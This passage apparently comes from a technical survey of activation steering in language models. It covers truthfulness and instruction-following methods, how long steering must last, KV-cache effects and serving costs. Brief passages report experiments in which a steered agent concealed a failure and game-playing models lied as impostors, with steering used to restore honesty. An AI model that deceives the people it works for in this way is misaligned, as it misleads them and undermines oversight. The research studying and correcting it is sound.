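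FASB also may not have been very selective. The researchers report cross-validation over two runs, and half of TruthfulQA's 817 questions is about 409. If the 407 detections come from one half, FASB flagged almost every answer. A threshold of zero, which flags every answer at the first check, scored 78.16, only 2.4 points below the best setting. To support selection, the researchers report that steering only the flagged answers at a fixed strength scored 82.08, while steering all answers at a fixed strength scored 76.11. But the results for steering all answers match their results for Inference-Time Intervention on all three measures, so the flagged-only and all-answer runs may also differ in their steering vectors.

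Deciding from the question alone worked less well than deciding after reading part of the answer, but the probes were trained on complete answers, which put the question-only version at a disadvantage. The probes' estimates of truthfulness for questions alone clustered between 0.3 and 0.5, giving little basis for a decision. A classifier trained on questions might do better.

Making the strength proportional to the deviation lowered True*Info by 1.5 points but raised MC1 by nearly 6. A likely reason is that a multiple-choice test compares the probabilities of ready-made answers instead of having the model write one. If FASB applies its probes to each answer, it steers the false-looking ones harder and so changes their scores directly. The same effect could explain its uneven gains on other multiple-choice tests. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 93.5% on StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending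 to a story, but only from 60.2% to 62.4% on MMLU.

When the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.6, True*Info fell from 78.37 to 63.29, possibly because FASB steered too few answers and started too late. Detections fell from 400 to 352, and 222 of them came after the twentieth token, too late for a ten-token deletion to reach the start of the answer. Truthfulness dropped by about 16 points and informativeness by only 2, whereas too much steering has the opposite effect, as the result at α = 100 shows. The paper suggests excessive intervention as the cause, but that is less likely because, by its own formula, a higher threshold means less intervention.

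### Testing a steered step before accepting it

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues that methods of this kind act only after an error has occurred, and that a model checking itself with its own internal representations may remain confidently wrong. Acting earlier requires a test that doesn't depend on seeing the error in the text. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, introduce DIRECTER, which compares the steered prediction with the unsteered one before accepting the token, so nothing has to be deleted.

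DIRECTER is meant to make models follow instructions in the prompt, such as a required format. It multiplies the cached keys of the instruction's tokens by 100, rather than adding a steering vector. This also multiplies the tokens' attention scores by 100, so an attention head that already gave an instruction token a positive score now puts nearly all its attention on such tokens. Factors from 10 to 100,000 give similar results, so DIRECTER adjusts the steering strength by changing how many layers it steers.

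After prefill, it scales the keys in one layer at a time and ranks the layers by how far this shifts the inputs and outputs of attention across the model. It then handles each token as follows:

1. It runs the model without steering and notes the probability of each token.
2. If the second most likely token has less than half the probability of the first, it keeps the unsteered prediction.
3. Otherwise, it runs the model again with all layers steered. It accepts the steered prediction if the new favourite had at least half the probability of the old favourite in the unsteered run.
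4. If the test fails, it halves the number of steered layers, keeping the most sensitive, and tries again. If steering a single layer also fails, it uses the unsteered prediction.

Suppose the user wants a letter in lowercase, and the unsteered model gives "Dear" a probability of 0.50 and "dear" 0.30. Because 0.30 is more than half of 0.50, DIRECTER tries steering. With all 32 layers steered, the most likely token becomes "lowercase", a word copied from the instruction. Its unsteered probability was 0.001, which is below 0.25 (half that of "Dear"), so DIRECTER rejects it. With 16 layers steered, the most likely token is "dear", which passes because its unsteered probability was 0.30. If the model then gives "friend" 0.90 and "Friend" 0.05, DIRECTER doesn't try steering, because 0.05 is less than half of 0.90.

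The half-probability rule keeps the text close to what the model would normally write, but it also limits what steering can correct, because it tests how probable a word is and not whether it is true. If the model assigns a false word a probability of 0.9, no alternative can pass.

Kang and Kim tested DIRECTER mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. IFEval checks whether answers obey instructions such as a ban on commas, and LIFBench does the same for long documents. GSM8K-Format asks for solutions to school math problems in a set format. PASTA and SpotLight are earlier methods that use a fixed setting to increase attention to instructions. The researchers tuned that setting on IFEval. The last column averages all seven underlying scores, three of which come from LIFBench.

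| Method | IFEval, whole prompts / single instructions | LIFBench | GSM8K-Format, format / answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 73.5 / 81.5 | 57.6 | 79.2 / 82.7 | 70.0 |
| Examples in the prompt | 74.8 / 82.2 | 51.8 | 98.9 / 87.1 | 71.2 |
| PASTA | 76.5 / 83.4 | 58.5 | 98.9 / 62.7 | 71.0 |
| SpotLight | 76.3 / 83.6 | 57.0 | 95.4 / 78.7 | 72.1 |
| DIRECTER | 78.8 / 84.8 | 62.0 | 99.1 / 86.9 | 76.5 |

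On GSM8K-Format, PASTA got the format right but lowered answer accuracy by 20 points, while DIRECTER improved both formatting and accuracy. Putting examples in the prompt, without any steering, did just as well on this test but lowered the score on LIFBench.

The acceptance test accounts for much of DIRECTER's advantage. With a fixed number of steered layers, the method was at best slightly better than no steering, and steering many layers made it much worse. The test also improved PASTA and SpotLight at their original settings, where both had steered too strongly. Kang and Kim also tried basing acceptance on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Scalena and colleagues use to set steering strength. On a fifth of IFEval, this reached at best 74.3%, compared with 78.2% for the half-probability rule and 72.6% without steering. Kang and Kim attribute the lower score to the divergence adding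 up small changes across the whole vocabulary, which can cause the test to reject a step whose most likely token is acceptable.

Part of DIRECTER's gain does not depend on steering the right tokens. Averaged over the two IFEval scores, accuracy was 77.5% without steering, 81.8% with DIRECTER, and 79.2% when DIRECTER scaled the keys of random prompt tokens instead of those of the instruction. The gains were smaller on four other models, ranging from 0.3 to 3.2 points. The main tests used prompts rewritten to separate the instructions from the task. The gain was also smaller on the original prompts, where the model had to identify the instructions itself, with accuracy rising from 78.3% to 80.1%.

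Kang and Kim also ran a small test of factuality with 210 prompts that contained a false claim. They added an instruction to favour reliable information and had DIRECTER strengthen it. The share of answers that corrected the claim rose from 94.3% to 96.7%, an increase of about five answers. The false claims came from the user, so the test does not cover errors the model introduces itself, which FASB tries to remove.

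## How long steering has to last

In tests of FASB, restarting the whole answer worked about as well as deleting its last ten tokens, which suggests that much depends on how an answer begins. If so, software might steer only the opening. Most of the methods described so far instead steer every token or check whether each one needs it.

### The argument for steering throughout

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* argues for a defence that stays active for the whole answer. The argument needs four premises:

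1. Misaligned behaviour corresponds to a direction in activation space, so an edit along that direction can correct it.
2. Safety training mainly governs the first few tokens of an answer, so a model can begin safely and go wrong later.
3. An edit confined to the opening would have the same weakness.
4. A gate that leaves aligned tokens alone can stay on without harming the model's other abilities.

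The first two premises come from earlier research. The paper's own benchmarks mostly support the fourth, although one of its two gates lowered Llama's exam scores. The third premise is unstated, and it doesn't follow from the second, because how deep safety training goes isn't evidence of how long the effect of an activation edit lasts. The second premise may even count against continuous steering. If the first few tokens largely decide whether a model refuses, getting those tokens right may be enough.

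The paper's experiments can't show how long steering has to last, because none of them stopped steering after the prompt or the opening of the answer. They steered either all tokens or only the answer's tokens.

### Stopping after the first tokens

Zhu and Zhu put the third premise to the test with Prefix Steering, which applies an ordinary steering vector at the first k positions and then switches off:

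αₜ = α if 0 ≤ t < k, otherwise 0

Position 0 is the last token of the prompt, whose activation produces the first token of the answer. With k = 1, the software edits once during prefill and not at all while the model writes. In one example, a user asks how to adapt a published method to make isotonitazene, a synthetic opioid. After one edit, the model begins with "Sorry" and goes on to refuse.

Such an edit can affect the rest of the answer through the altered keys and values it leaves in the KV cache and through the words it leads the model to write. For example, a model that has written "Sorry" will probably refuse even if its cache contains no keys or values altered by steering.

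Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't separate the two routes. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, do so in a study of whether models act on good and bad internal states. They built a vector from the difference between a model's activations on passages about positive states, such as relief, and negative ones, such as dread. The model then described two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each. The researchers steered it only during the turns about one zone, switched steering off, and asked which zone it would continue in. They measured its preference as

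log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

They then reran the same conversation without steering, which kept the words but produced a clean cache. Suppose the steered zone gets a probability of 0.7 with the original cache and 0.6 with the clean one, and the other zone gets the rest. The preferences, measured as log-odds, are 0.85 and 0.41, so the words account for 0.41 and the cache for the other 0.44.

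Both routes had an effect. In a second test, the model wrote all the descriptions without steering, and the researchers then steered it only while rebuilding the cache from that text. The cache effect was about as large as before, and it was robust in five of seven models, all except Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B. Negative steering during the rebuild could reverse a preference for a zone that the text described favourably. This is good evidence that the cache alone can carry a general leaning. But the test measured only one short choice, so it doesn't show that the cache could sustain a behaviour through a long answer.

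*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) deliberately steers through the cache. It changes the stored keys and values at one position after prefill, and the model then generates text normally. The paper argues that repeated edits amplify one another across layers and tokens, which can't happen with a single change to the cache.

### How one edit can replace a prompt

A written instruction also acts only at the start, by adding tokens that later tokens attend to. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under some conditions, editing an existing token can have exactly the same effect on an attention head as adding a prompt token.

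A head's output is a weighted average of values. Suppose the last token of the user's message has weight 2 and value 1, and the other tokens together have weight 2 and value 0. Adding a prompt token with weight 6 and value 5 gives an output of

(2·1 + 6·5 + 2·0) / (2 + 6 + 2) = 3.2

Without the prompt token, an edit can give the last token weight 8 and value 4. The output is then (8·4 + 2·0)/(8 + 2) = 3.2, the same as with the prompt token, because the edited token contributes as much as the two tokens did together. To set the weight and value separately, the edit needs a direction in activation space that changes the token's weight but not its value.

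The edit is built for one reading token, but it stays exact for many others. If a head's queries have 128 numbers, the query can change freely along 126 or 127 dimensions and the edit will still be exact. For queries outside this exact set, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from it. The set shrinks with longer prompts and with edits at more positions. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the errors grew with distance and generally with the number of tokens, as the theory predicts.

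Zhu and Zhu also give a rule for replacing many weak edits with one strong one. Instead of adding a vector at strength λ to several positions, the software adds it to one of them at strength

β = λ · (total attention on the steered positions) / (attention on the chosen position)

Suppose a model is steered at four positions with strength 0.1, and a later token gives them attention weights of 4, 1, 2 and 1. To have the same effect, a single edit at the first position needs a strength of 0.1 × 8/4 = 0.2. At the second position, which gets less attention, it needs 0.8. The rule works because attention adds up the contributions of all positions, and it is exact if the edits leave the attention weights unchanged. When Zhu and Zhu replaced steering at 128 positions with a single edit, the predicted strength gave the smallest average error of the strengths they tried.

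These results cover one attention computation with everything else held fixed. The right β depends on which token is attending, and under continuous steering the number of steered positions grows with the answer, so no single strength is right throughout. Matching several heads at once may also be impossible. In practice, Zhu and Zhu use difference-in-means vectors instead of the edits they construct in the proof. They describe the two as highly correlated, but in their appendix they claim only partial alignment. The theory makes it plausible that a brief edit could work like a prompt, but experiments are needed to test whether it does.

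### Short steering against its rivals

Zhu and Zhu tested four models, Qwen 3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B, on five tasks. Three tasks were refusing harmful requests, responding positively to negative text, and responding politely to impolite text. The other two were giving the final answer to a mathematics problem in a LaTeX box and giving it in plain text. To measure how much steering reduced capability, they used accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for the first three tasks and accuracy on the mathematics problems for the other two. They used a judge model to determine whether each response showed the wanted behaviour.

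They applied difference-in-means vectors both by plain addition and with COAST, a method from *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that rotates an activation to a set angle. They used 50 tuning examples to choose the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's capability score.

Steering only one or five positions often gave much of the control of full steering and usually preserved capability better. On OLMo 3 7B, lengthening a short steered prefix increased refusals only modestly and reduced accuracy on MMLU-Pro further. A stronger edit could partly make up for steering fewer positions.

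The formatting tasks are stronger evidence than the refusals that a brief edit can have a lasting effect. The rest of a refusal follows almost automatically from its first word. But the format of a final answer shows only after the reasoning, in responses of up to 4,096 tokens, and a brief edit still influenced it. The vector came from prompts with and without the formatting instruction, so the edit may have substituted for that instruction.

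Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models already tend to box mathematical answers, which would make it easier to prompt for boxed answers than for plain text.

On OLMo 3 7B, they also compared short prefixes with linear and exponential decay and with two adaptive rules, the divergence rule of Scalena and colleagues and ACT's probe-scaled strength. In several settings, full steering or one of these schedules gave stronger control than a short prefix, but none consistently improved both control and capability. Steering five positions gave more control than steering one but preserved less capability. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) had earlier proposed strong steering that fades over the answer, because constant steering caused problems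 in multi-step reasoning.

The comparison may favour short prefixes. Zhu and Zhu tuned the prefix strengths for each model and task, but used the original papers' constants for the adaptive rules. They also tried only four strengths for plain addition, each ten times the last. Full steering repeats its edit at every token, so its useful range of strengths is probably narrower, and a grid this coarse could easily miss that range.

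None of the five tasks tests whether answers are true. ACT was designed for truthfulness, so even though it is included here, the results don't show whether a brief edit could replace it for that purpose.

### Training a vector for the prompt

Zhu and Zhu reuse ordinary vectors, whereas Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, train vectors specifically to act on the prompt. They learn each vector's direction and strength together from 72 examples of a concept, and apply it only at the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. For comparison, they train other vectors the same way but apply them at every token of the prompt and answer.

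The table lists results for Gemma 2 9B first, then Qwen 2.5 32B. AxBench scores run from 0 to 2. The mathematics problems come from a reduced version of GSM8K, with prompts of about 1,000 tokens. The third column gives the steering score for the same answers, and the last column gives the score when the user asks the model to avoid the concept.

| Method | AxBench | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Steering on GSM8K | Steering against instructions |
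|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | 93.0 / 97.0 | – | – |
| Written instruction | 1.075 / 1.060 | 88.6 / 93.4 | 1.33 / 1.47 | 0.08 / 0.13 |
| Every token | 0.886 / 0.982 | 4.2 / 6.9 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.85 / 0.93 |
| Every token, half strength | – | 59.1 / 77.6 | – | 0.17 / 0.14 |
| Four prompt tokens | 0.905 / 1.102 | 66.8 / 79.2 | 0.58 / 1.08 | 0.60 / 0.78 |

Steering every token almost destroys the models' ability to solve the problems. Four edited tokens do far less damage and score slightly higher on AxBench. (Some of the lost accuracy is a scoring effect. A model steered towards programming may write correct code without working out the number, which counts as wrong.)

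Halving the strength of full steering also restores much of the accuracy. With a simpler training objective, half-strength steering was more accurate than the four-token edit, at 75.2% against 68.4% on Gemma and 82.0% against 78.2% on Qwen. But it loses the ability to override contrary instructions, which the four-token edit largely keeps. The advantage of editing only the prompt is therefore that it combines accuracy with this ability.

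Long prompts weaken the edit on smaller models. On the GSM8K prompts, Gemma 2 9B's score for expressing the concept was 0.61 with four edited tokens and 1.35 with full steering. Four tokens among a thousand probably get too little attention. In tests with short prompts, editing the whole prompt made the concept more prominent but lowered the overall score, so editing more of the prompt is not a simple solution.

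Bao and colleagues conclude that vectors made for full steering, including differences in means, can't simply be moved to the prompt. Their two kinds of trained vector point in quite different directions, with cosine similarities below 0.25. Zhu and Zhu nevertheless got useful results by applying differences in means at a single prompt token. This may be because their tasks were easier, since getting a refusal or a polite tone is easier than adding an arbitrary concept to unrelated answers. It may also have helped that Zhu and Zhu computed their vectors from activations at the last prompt token, where they applied them.

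### When edits last too long

The persistence that makes brief steering work becomes a problem in long conversations. Chat software normally keeps the KV cache from one turn to the next. With continuous steering, the cache holds altered keys and values from every earlier reply, and the model reads them while the software steers it again.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured the effect over 20 turns with Qwen 3 8B and five concepts. Each conversation began with an ordinary request, followed by 19 that required the model to remember the conversation. The table gives the share of replies that both expressed the concept and were fluent. The last method in the table is the paper's own.

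| Method | First turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 36% | 10% |
| Linear-AcT | 52% | 37% |
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Contrastive Covariance Subspaces | 93% | 80% |

Contrastive Activation Addition fell into repetition loops. The paper links the decline of the steering baselines to persistent caching, but the generated text could also be responsible, since models tend to continue a pattern of repetitive replies. The system prompt also became less effective, even though it put no steered activations in the cache. Rerunning the same text without steering, as Berg and Kaiser do, would show how much the cached activations and the text each contribute.

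One way to reduce repetition is to steer fewer tokens. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* found less repetition in a ten-turn compassion test when gates skipped tokens that were already aligned. It found the same over five turns in a second test, where a simulated user questioned an agent about a failure it was concealing. In that test, the model repeated earlier sentences most under uniform steering. Under StMP, which moves each token in proportion to its distance from the boundary, it repeated them about as little as an honest unsteered model. All three methods kept the answers honest and coherent, so the gate reduced repetition here but did not improve control.

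A gate reduces the number of altered cache entries, which could explain these results. But it also changes the words the model generates, and the published comparison of whole conversations doesn't isolate the cache's effect. Rebuilding the cache from the plain text before each new turn would remove the hidden edits but keep the steered words, and Berg and Kaiser found that the words alone still influence later behaviour.

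### Behaviours that may need later steering

An early edit should work for behaviours that the opening largely determines, such as refusing, or that apply to the whole answer, such as tone and format. The clearest evidence that a behaviour can depend on timing comes from grammar. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues steered verb tense in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025). In one test, they had Llama repeat "It is snowing" while steering it towards the past tense.

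| Where they steered | Output |
|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Generated token just before the verb | It was snowing. |
| First token of the verb | It is snowing. |
| Newest token at every generation step | It was a day… |

The edit worked when applied at "It", the last token before the model chose the verb, but had no effect one token later. Steering at every generation step produced the past tense but also changed the topic. Editing every token of the verb in the prompt also worked for this task, but when the model had to put a sentence into another tense, only steering during generation succeeded. Klerings and colleagues examined only three examples per task for this part of the study, so the results show that timing can matter, but not how often it does.

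Long interactions may also need lasting steering, because the reason for misbehaving may arise only midway. In the social game *Among Us*, hidden impostors lie to the other players. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that steering impostors towards honesty with StTP, which moves misaligned tokens to a fixed target, raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95%. The steering could act throughout the game, but without a comparison against a brief initial edit, the result doesn't show that lasting steering was necessary.

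Preventing false statements plausibly requires steering later in generation too. A model may commit to a false claim at one word, and a probe may detect it only several words later. An early edit might make the model more cautious in general, but it is unlikely to supply the right fact when it is needed.

*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) supports this indirectly. Jumle stored the change that a piece of information caused in a model's late-layer activations, then added it back in a later conversation on the same subject. Qwen 3.5 models cleanly used a fact stored this way at most 15% of the time, compared with 96% to 98% when the fact was in the context. General leanings carried over, but only within a narrow range of strengths. Jumle argues that a fixed shift can preserve only what is the same for every question, while attention recomputes what a fact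 implies for each one. His shifts replaced missing text, which is harder than drawing out something the model has already learned. A direct test would compare a short prefix with a token gate on TruthfulQA, using the same vector for both.

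## What real-time steering costs in computation and delay

The choice between a short prefix and a token gate also depends on the computing resources and time each requires. Developers use some of these before deployment, when they prepare a vector and choose its settings. At run time, users may wait longer for the first token or for each later one, and the server may need more memory or handle fewer requests at once.

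### Preparing a vector and its settings

A difference in means takes little computation, since the model only has to process the example prompts. Choosing the layer and the strength takes much more. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tested StTP on Llama 3.3 70B across 80 layers and seven strengths. Trying every combination on all 112 honesty prompts would mean generating and judging 62,720 answers. The best layer was about a third of the way through Llama and about halfway through Qwen, so each new model needs its own search. The paper suggests searching only the middle layers, with fewer test prompts and the same range of strengths for every behaviour.

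Some methods need separate training for each concept. Jin and colleagues cite about 666 trillion operations per concept for ReFT-r1, which learns its steering direction. Gemma 2 2B uses roughly the same amount of computation to process 130,000 tokens. FLAS and HyperSteer avoid training for each concept because each method trains one network for many concepts. This moves the computation to the initial training run, which developers must repeat for each language model.

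### Counting the operations

For each token, a forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so Llama 3.1 8B needs about 16 billion. Each of its activation vectors has 4,096 numbers, so the inner product h·v takes about 8,200 operations, and adding αv takes another 8,200. Together these are about one millionth of the operations in the forward pass. The four formulas of CLABS, the gate with feedback, add about a dozen more. A rule that reads and edits all 32 layers would add about 0.003% to the forward pass's computation.

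Methods that run another network need more operations. To find which of 32,768 features are active, a sparse autoencoder multiplies the activation by a matrix of 4,096 by 32,768 numbers. This takes about 270 million operations, or 1.7% of the forward pass, and reconstructing the activation takes as many again. Eshraghi and colleagues use the autoencoder only to build the vector for CFP and CLABS, so these avoid the extra computation. Their gate that steers the tokens the autoencoder represents best has to run the autoencoder at every token.

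FLAS passes each activation three times through a block of 97.6 million parameters. On Gemma 2 2B, that adds about 11% to the arithmetic.

### Measured delay for a single request

Measured delays don't always follow these counts. The tests of StTP and StMP used the first question from each of 80 conversations in MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, with answers of up to 2,048 tokens. Jin and colleagues timed FLAS and the methods compared with it on 128 generated tokens and averaged the times over ten runs.

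A third set of measurements comes from robotics. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered π0.5, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Their method, which is unrelated to the COAST that rotates activations to a set angle, multiplies the activation by a matrix that favours directions seen in successful attempts at a task. They compared it with adding a difference-in-means vector and adding a vector from a sparse autoencoder.

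All the tests in the table ran one request at a time.

| Model and hardware | Method | Prefill (ms) | Each token, or each robot call (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, four H100s | Unsteered | – | 60.88 |
| | Uniform steering | – | 60.62 |
| | StTP | – | 60.84 |
| | StMP | – | 61.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B, one A100 | Unsteered | 35.0 | 34.1 |
| | Difference in means | 35.9 | 34.5 |
| | HyperSteer | 124.1 | 34.8 |
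| | FLAS | 55.1 | 51.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, one A100 | Unsteered | 57.0 | 57.2 |
| | Difference in means | 59.8 | 57.0 |
| | HyperSteer | 182.3 | 57.9 |
| | FLAS | 93.6 | 79.5 |
| π0.5, one B200 | Unsteered | – | 127.12 |
| | Difference in means | – | 158.58 |
| | Autoencoder vector | – | 157.40 |
| | Matrix (COAST) | – | 157.97 |

On Llama, the four conditions differed in speed by about 1%, and the unsteered model was slower than the uniformly steered one, so the differences are noise. Checking each token against a boundary added no measurable delay in this test.

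HyperSteer runs a network about as large as the language model to turn the concept description into a vector, which makes prefill more than three times as long. After that, it only adds the vector. FLAS slows prefill less but adds 52% to the time per token on the smaller model and 39% on the larger one. For a prompt of this length on Gemma 2 2B, HyperSteer adds 89 ms at the start, which equals the extra time FLAS needs for about five tokens. Because FLAS also slows prefill somewhat, HyperSteer is quicker overall for any answer longer than about four tokens.

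FLAS's measured overhead on Gemma 2 2B is nearly five times its share of the arithmetic. Jin and colleagues say that they have not optimised the code, and they expect an overhead of 25% to 30% once they do. The unsteered model was also slow, taking 34 ms per token, although an A100 can read its weights (about 5 GB) from memory in roughly 3 ms. Most of that time probably went on launching small operations one after another, and FLAS adds many more of them.

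The robot results are harder to explain because all three methods added about 30 ms (24%) to each call, even though multiplying by a matrix takes hundreds of times as much arithmetic as adding a vector. The delays were similar, so the arithmetic can't be the main cause. Miao and colleagues conclude that the delay comes from dispatching the hook, the code that interrupts the model at the chosen layer to run the edit.

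But they didn't time a hook that does nothing. Their hook runs ten times per call, so each run would have to take about 3 ms, which is a long time for a short function. Elsewhere in the same paper, they put the overhead of steering at less than 0.1 ms per step on an A100. The Llama tests also used hooks and showed no delay. More likely, the hook prevented the software from running the rest of the model in an optimised form. This matters because commercial servers depend on such optimisations.

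### Why a cheap edit can slow a server

A GPU runs small programs called kernels. If the CPU has to launch each kernel separately, launching them can take longer than running them. Serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang, which run models for many users, avoid this delay with CUDA graphs. The engine records the whole sequence of kernels once, and the GPU replays it for every forward pass without waiting for the CPU to launch each kernel. The recording fixes the order of the kernels, the shapes of their inputs and the memory addresses they use.

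An ordinary hook is Python code that runs on the CPU, so the recorded graph can't include it. The engine must either run without the graph and launch every kernel separately, or split the graph into segments and run the hook between them. A gate written as "if the reading is below the threshold, add the vector" adds further delay, because the CPU has to wait for the GPU to compute the reading before it can check the condition.

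The second difficulty is continuous batching. To keep the GPU busy, the engine assembles a new batch for every forward pass and stacks the activations for all current requests into one table, with one row per token. Suppose request A has a five-token prompt to process and needs no steering, while B and C are each generating one token, B with a refusal vector and C with an honesty vector. The table has seven rows, and only the sixth and seventh need edits. At the next step, A has finished its prompt and contributes one row, so the edits move to rows two and three. Adding one vector to the whole table, as research code often does, would steer every user's answer.

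*ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes a system that handles both problems inside vLLM. It compiles each steering or monitoring method into kernels that become part of the recorded graph. A small table at a fixed memory address holds one bit for each pairing of a request and a method. The engine updates these bits before every forward pass without changing the graph, and the kernels read them to determine which rows to edit.

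A gate works the same way. In ORIGAMI's version of CAST, a kernel at layer 12 checks the condition for each token and stores the result in GPU memory. Kernels at layers 15 to 23 read the result and add the refusal vector where the condition holds. The result never needs to go to the CPU. Checking each token makes this version closer to a token gate than the original CAST is. In effect, the software always computes h + m·αv, with m set to zero where the condition fails.

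Because the kernels run at every token, whether the gate is open or shut, steering a fifth of the tokens takes about as long as steering all of them. The case for selective steering therefore depends on the quality of the text rather than speed.

### Throughput with many users

Blum and colleagues tested nine methods, most for steering and the rest for monitoring, on four models with 8 billion to 123 billion parameters. They kept the server fully loaded by sending 250 requests at once, each with 512 input tokens and 128 output tokens. The smaller models ran on two A100s and the largest on eight. The methods reduced throughput (total tokens processed per second) by 1.84% on average. Steering every layer reduced it the most, a probe on one layer was among the methods that reduced it least, and CAST fell in between. Qwen 3 8B ran slightly faster with some methods than with none, which the researchers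 traced to a change in memory layout, so differences of about 1% mean little.

The slowdown grows as a server runs more methods at once. With six active on Llama 3.1 8B, throughput was 9.7% below that of ordinary vLLM, and it recovered as the researchers switched the methods off one by one. Switching takes microseconds because ORIGAMI disables the relevant kernels in the recorded graph. Restarting vLLM to do the same took 28 seconds for this model and 60 seconds for larger ones, and the server can't respond to requests during a restart.

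ORIGAMI was also compared on Llama 3.1 8B with EasySteer, a steering framework built on vLLM, and with NNsight and TransformerLens, which are tools for studying models. The four methods in the table include CAST and a simpler refusal vector.

| Software and task | Increase in time between tokens | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| ORIGAMI, four steering methods | up to 8% | up to 6% |
| EasySteer, one fixed vector, inside the graph | close to ORIGAMI | close to ORIGAMI |
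| EasySteer, split graph | up to 68% | up to 39% |
| EasySteer, no graph, the same four methods | 148–510% | 56–82% |
| NNsight and TransformerLens, one vector or probe | 154–494% | 85–99.8% |

Static steering therefore adds almost no overhead in either serving system. The systems differ on conditional steering, which EasySteer's fast mode does not support. Running CAST in EasySteer means giving up the graph, and that loss, rather than the gate's arithmetic, causes almost all of the slowdown.

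These comparisons come from the developers of a competing system, and EasySteer could add conditional steering to its fast mode. The tests measured only speed. Blum and colleagues fixed the output length so that a vector's content could not affect the result, and they used random vectors where no published ones existed.

Steering can change the length of answers, so measuring only the time per token can miss a large part of the delay. With uniform compassion steering at high strengths, Llama 3.3 70B's answers grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. At 61 ms per token, that would increase the time per answer from about 22 seconds to 61, though developers would normally choose a lower strength. StTP and StMP kept answers no longer than those of a well-behaved unsteered model.

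Blum and colleagues tested methods that read activations, add a vector, or add one only when a condition is met. None of these methods stores information from one token to the next or deletes tokens. CLABS would need to store a running error for each request and track it as requests move around in the batch, which looks feasible with another fixed table. Backtracking, which deletes tokens, would have to involve the engine's scheduler. ORIGAMI already copies probe scores to the CPU between forward passes, when the engine plans its next batch, so a decision to delete tokens could take effect then.

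### Reading attention weights

Some rules, such as Zhu and Zhu's formula for replacing many edits with one, use attention weights, which measure how strongly one token attends to another. Serving engines normally compute attention with FlashAttention, which processes the keys in blocks and discards the weights as it goes, because storing them all would take memory that grows with the square of the text's length.

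ORIGAMI includes a modified version that keeps only the weights above a chosen threshold. The weights for each token sum to one, so at most 100 of them can exceed 0.01, however long the text. With 16,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, the modified version added 4.9% to the time between tokens, compared with 22.7% for computing the weights a second time. A rule that uses only activations avoids both delays.

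### Memory and shared prompts

A steering vector for Llama 3.1 8B takes about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number. In the tests on Llama 3.3 70B, steering raised memory use from 141.7 to 142.0 GB. The paper attributes the increase to the vector and its statistics, but these should take only kilobytes, so most of the 0.3 GB probably has another cause.

Larger components matter more because they take memory from the KV cache, which limits how many requests a server can handle at once. Blum and colleagues ran five sparse autoencoders alongside Llama 3.1 70B on four A100s. The autoencoders took up 11.5 GB on each GPU, leaving room for about 35 long requests at a time. Disabling their kernels increased the rate of completed requests by 12%. Returning their memory to the cache increased it by a further 20% and allowed about 50 requests at a time. The memory a monitor occupies can therefore slow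 a server even when the monitor isn't running.

On smaller test loads across four models, one autoencoder added 2.6% to 9.1% to the time between tokens, and five added 13.5% to 42.8%.

Steering can also prevent requests from sharing a cache. Many requests to a server begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt, and engines save work by storing its keys and values once. If the software steers those tokens for some users and not for others, the stored keys and values differ and the two groups can't share them. ORIGAMI doesn't yet support different methods for requests that share a stored prefix.

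This favours methods that don't edit the start of the prompt. An edit at the last prompt token, as in Zhu and Zhu's shortest version, leaves the keys and values of all earlier tokens unchanged. Bao and colleagues also edit the first two tokens, which changes the keys and values that every later token attends to in the layers above. StTP and StMP have the same problem when they steer the prompt as well as the answer, which recovered much more honesty than steering the answer alone. Serving them efficiently would require a separate stored copy of the system prompt for steered requests.

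### Rules that need more than one pass

An extra forward pass adds far more computation and delay than any gate. With one property to steer, the divergence rule of Scalena and colleagues needs three passes per token. The unsteered and full-strength passes can run in parallel, but the final pass can't start until both finish. If a pass takes 61 ms and running two together takes no longer, each token takes 122 ms. A fully loaded server has no spare capacity for the extra passes, so generation throughput could fall to about a third.

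*SteerVLM* (Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) steers models that answer questions about images. Its trained module adjusts the activation at each layer, using activations from two short prompts that describe the wanted behaviour and its opposite. It also uses the activation that the same input would have had without steering at any earlier layer. Obtaining that activation presumably requires a second, unsteered run of the model, which would roughly double the computation. The second run would also need its own KV cache, since the steered run's keys and values already contain the effects of steering. The researchers call the module lightweight because its parameters amount to 0.14% of the model's, but that figure does not include the computation for the second run.

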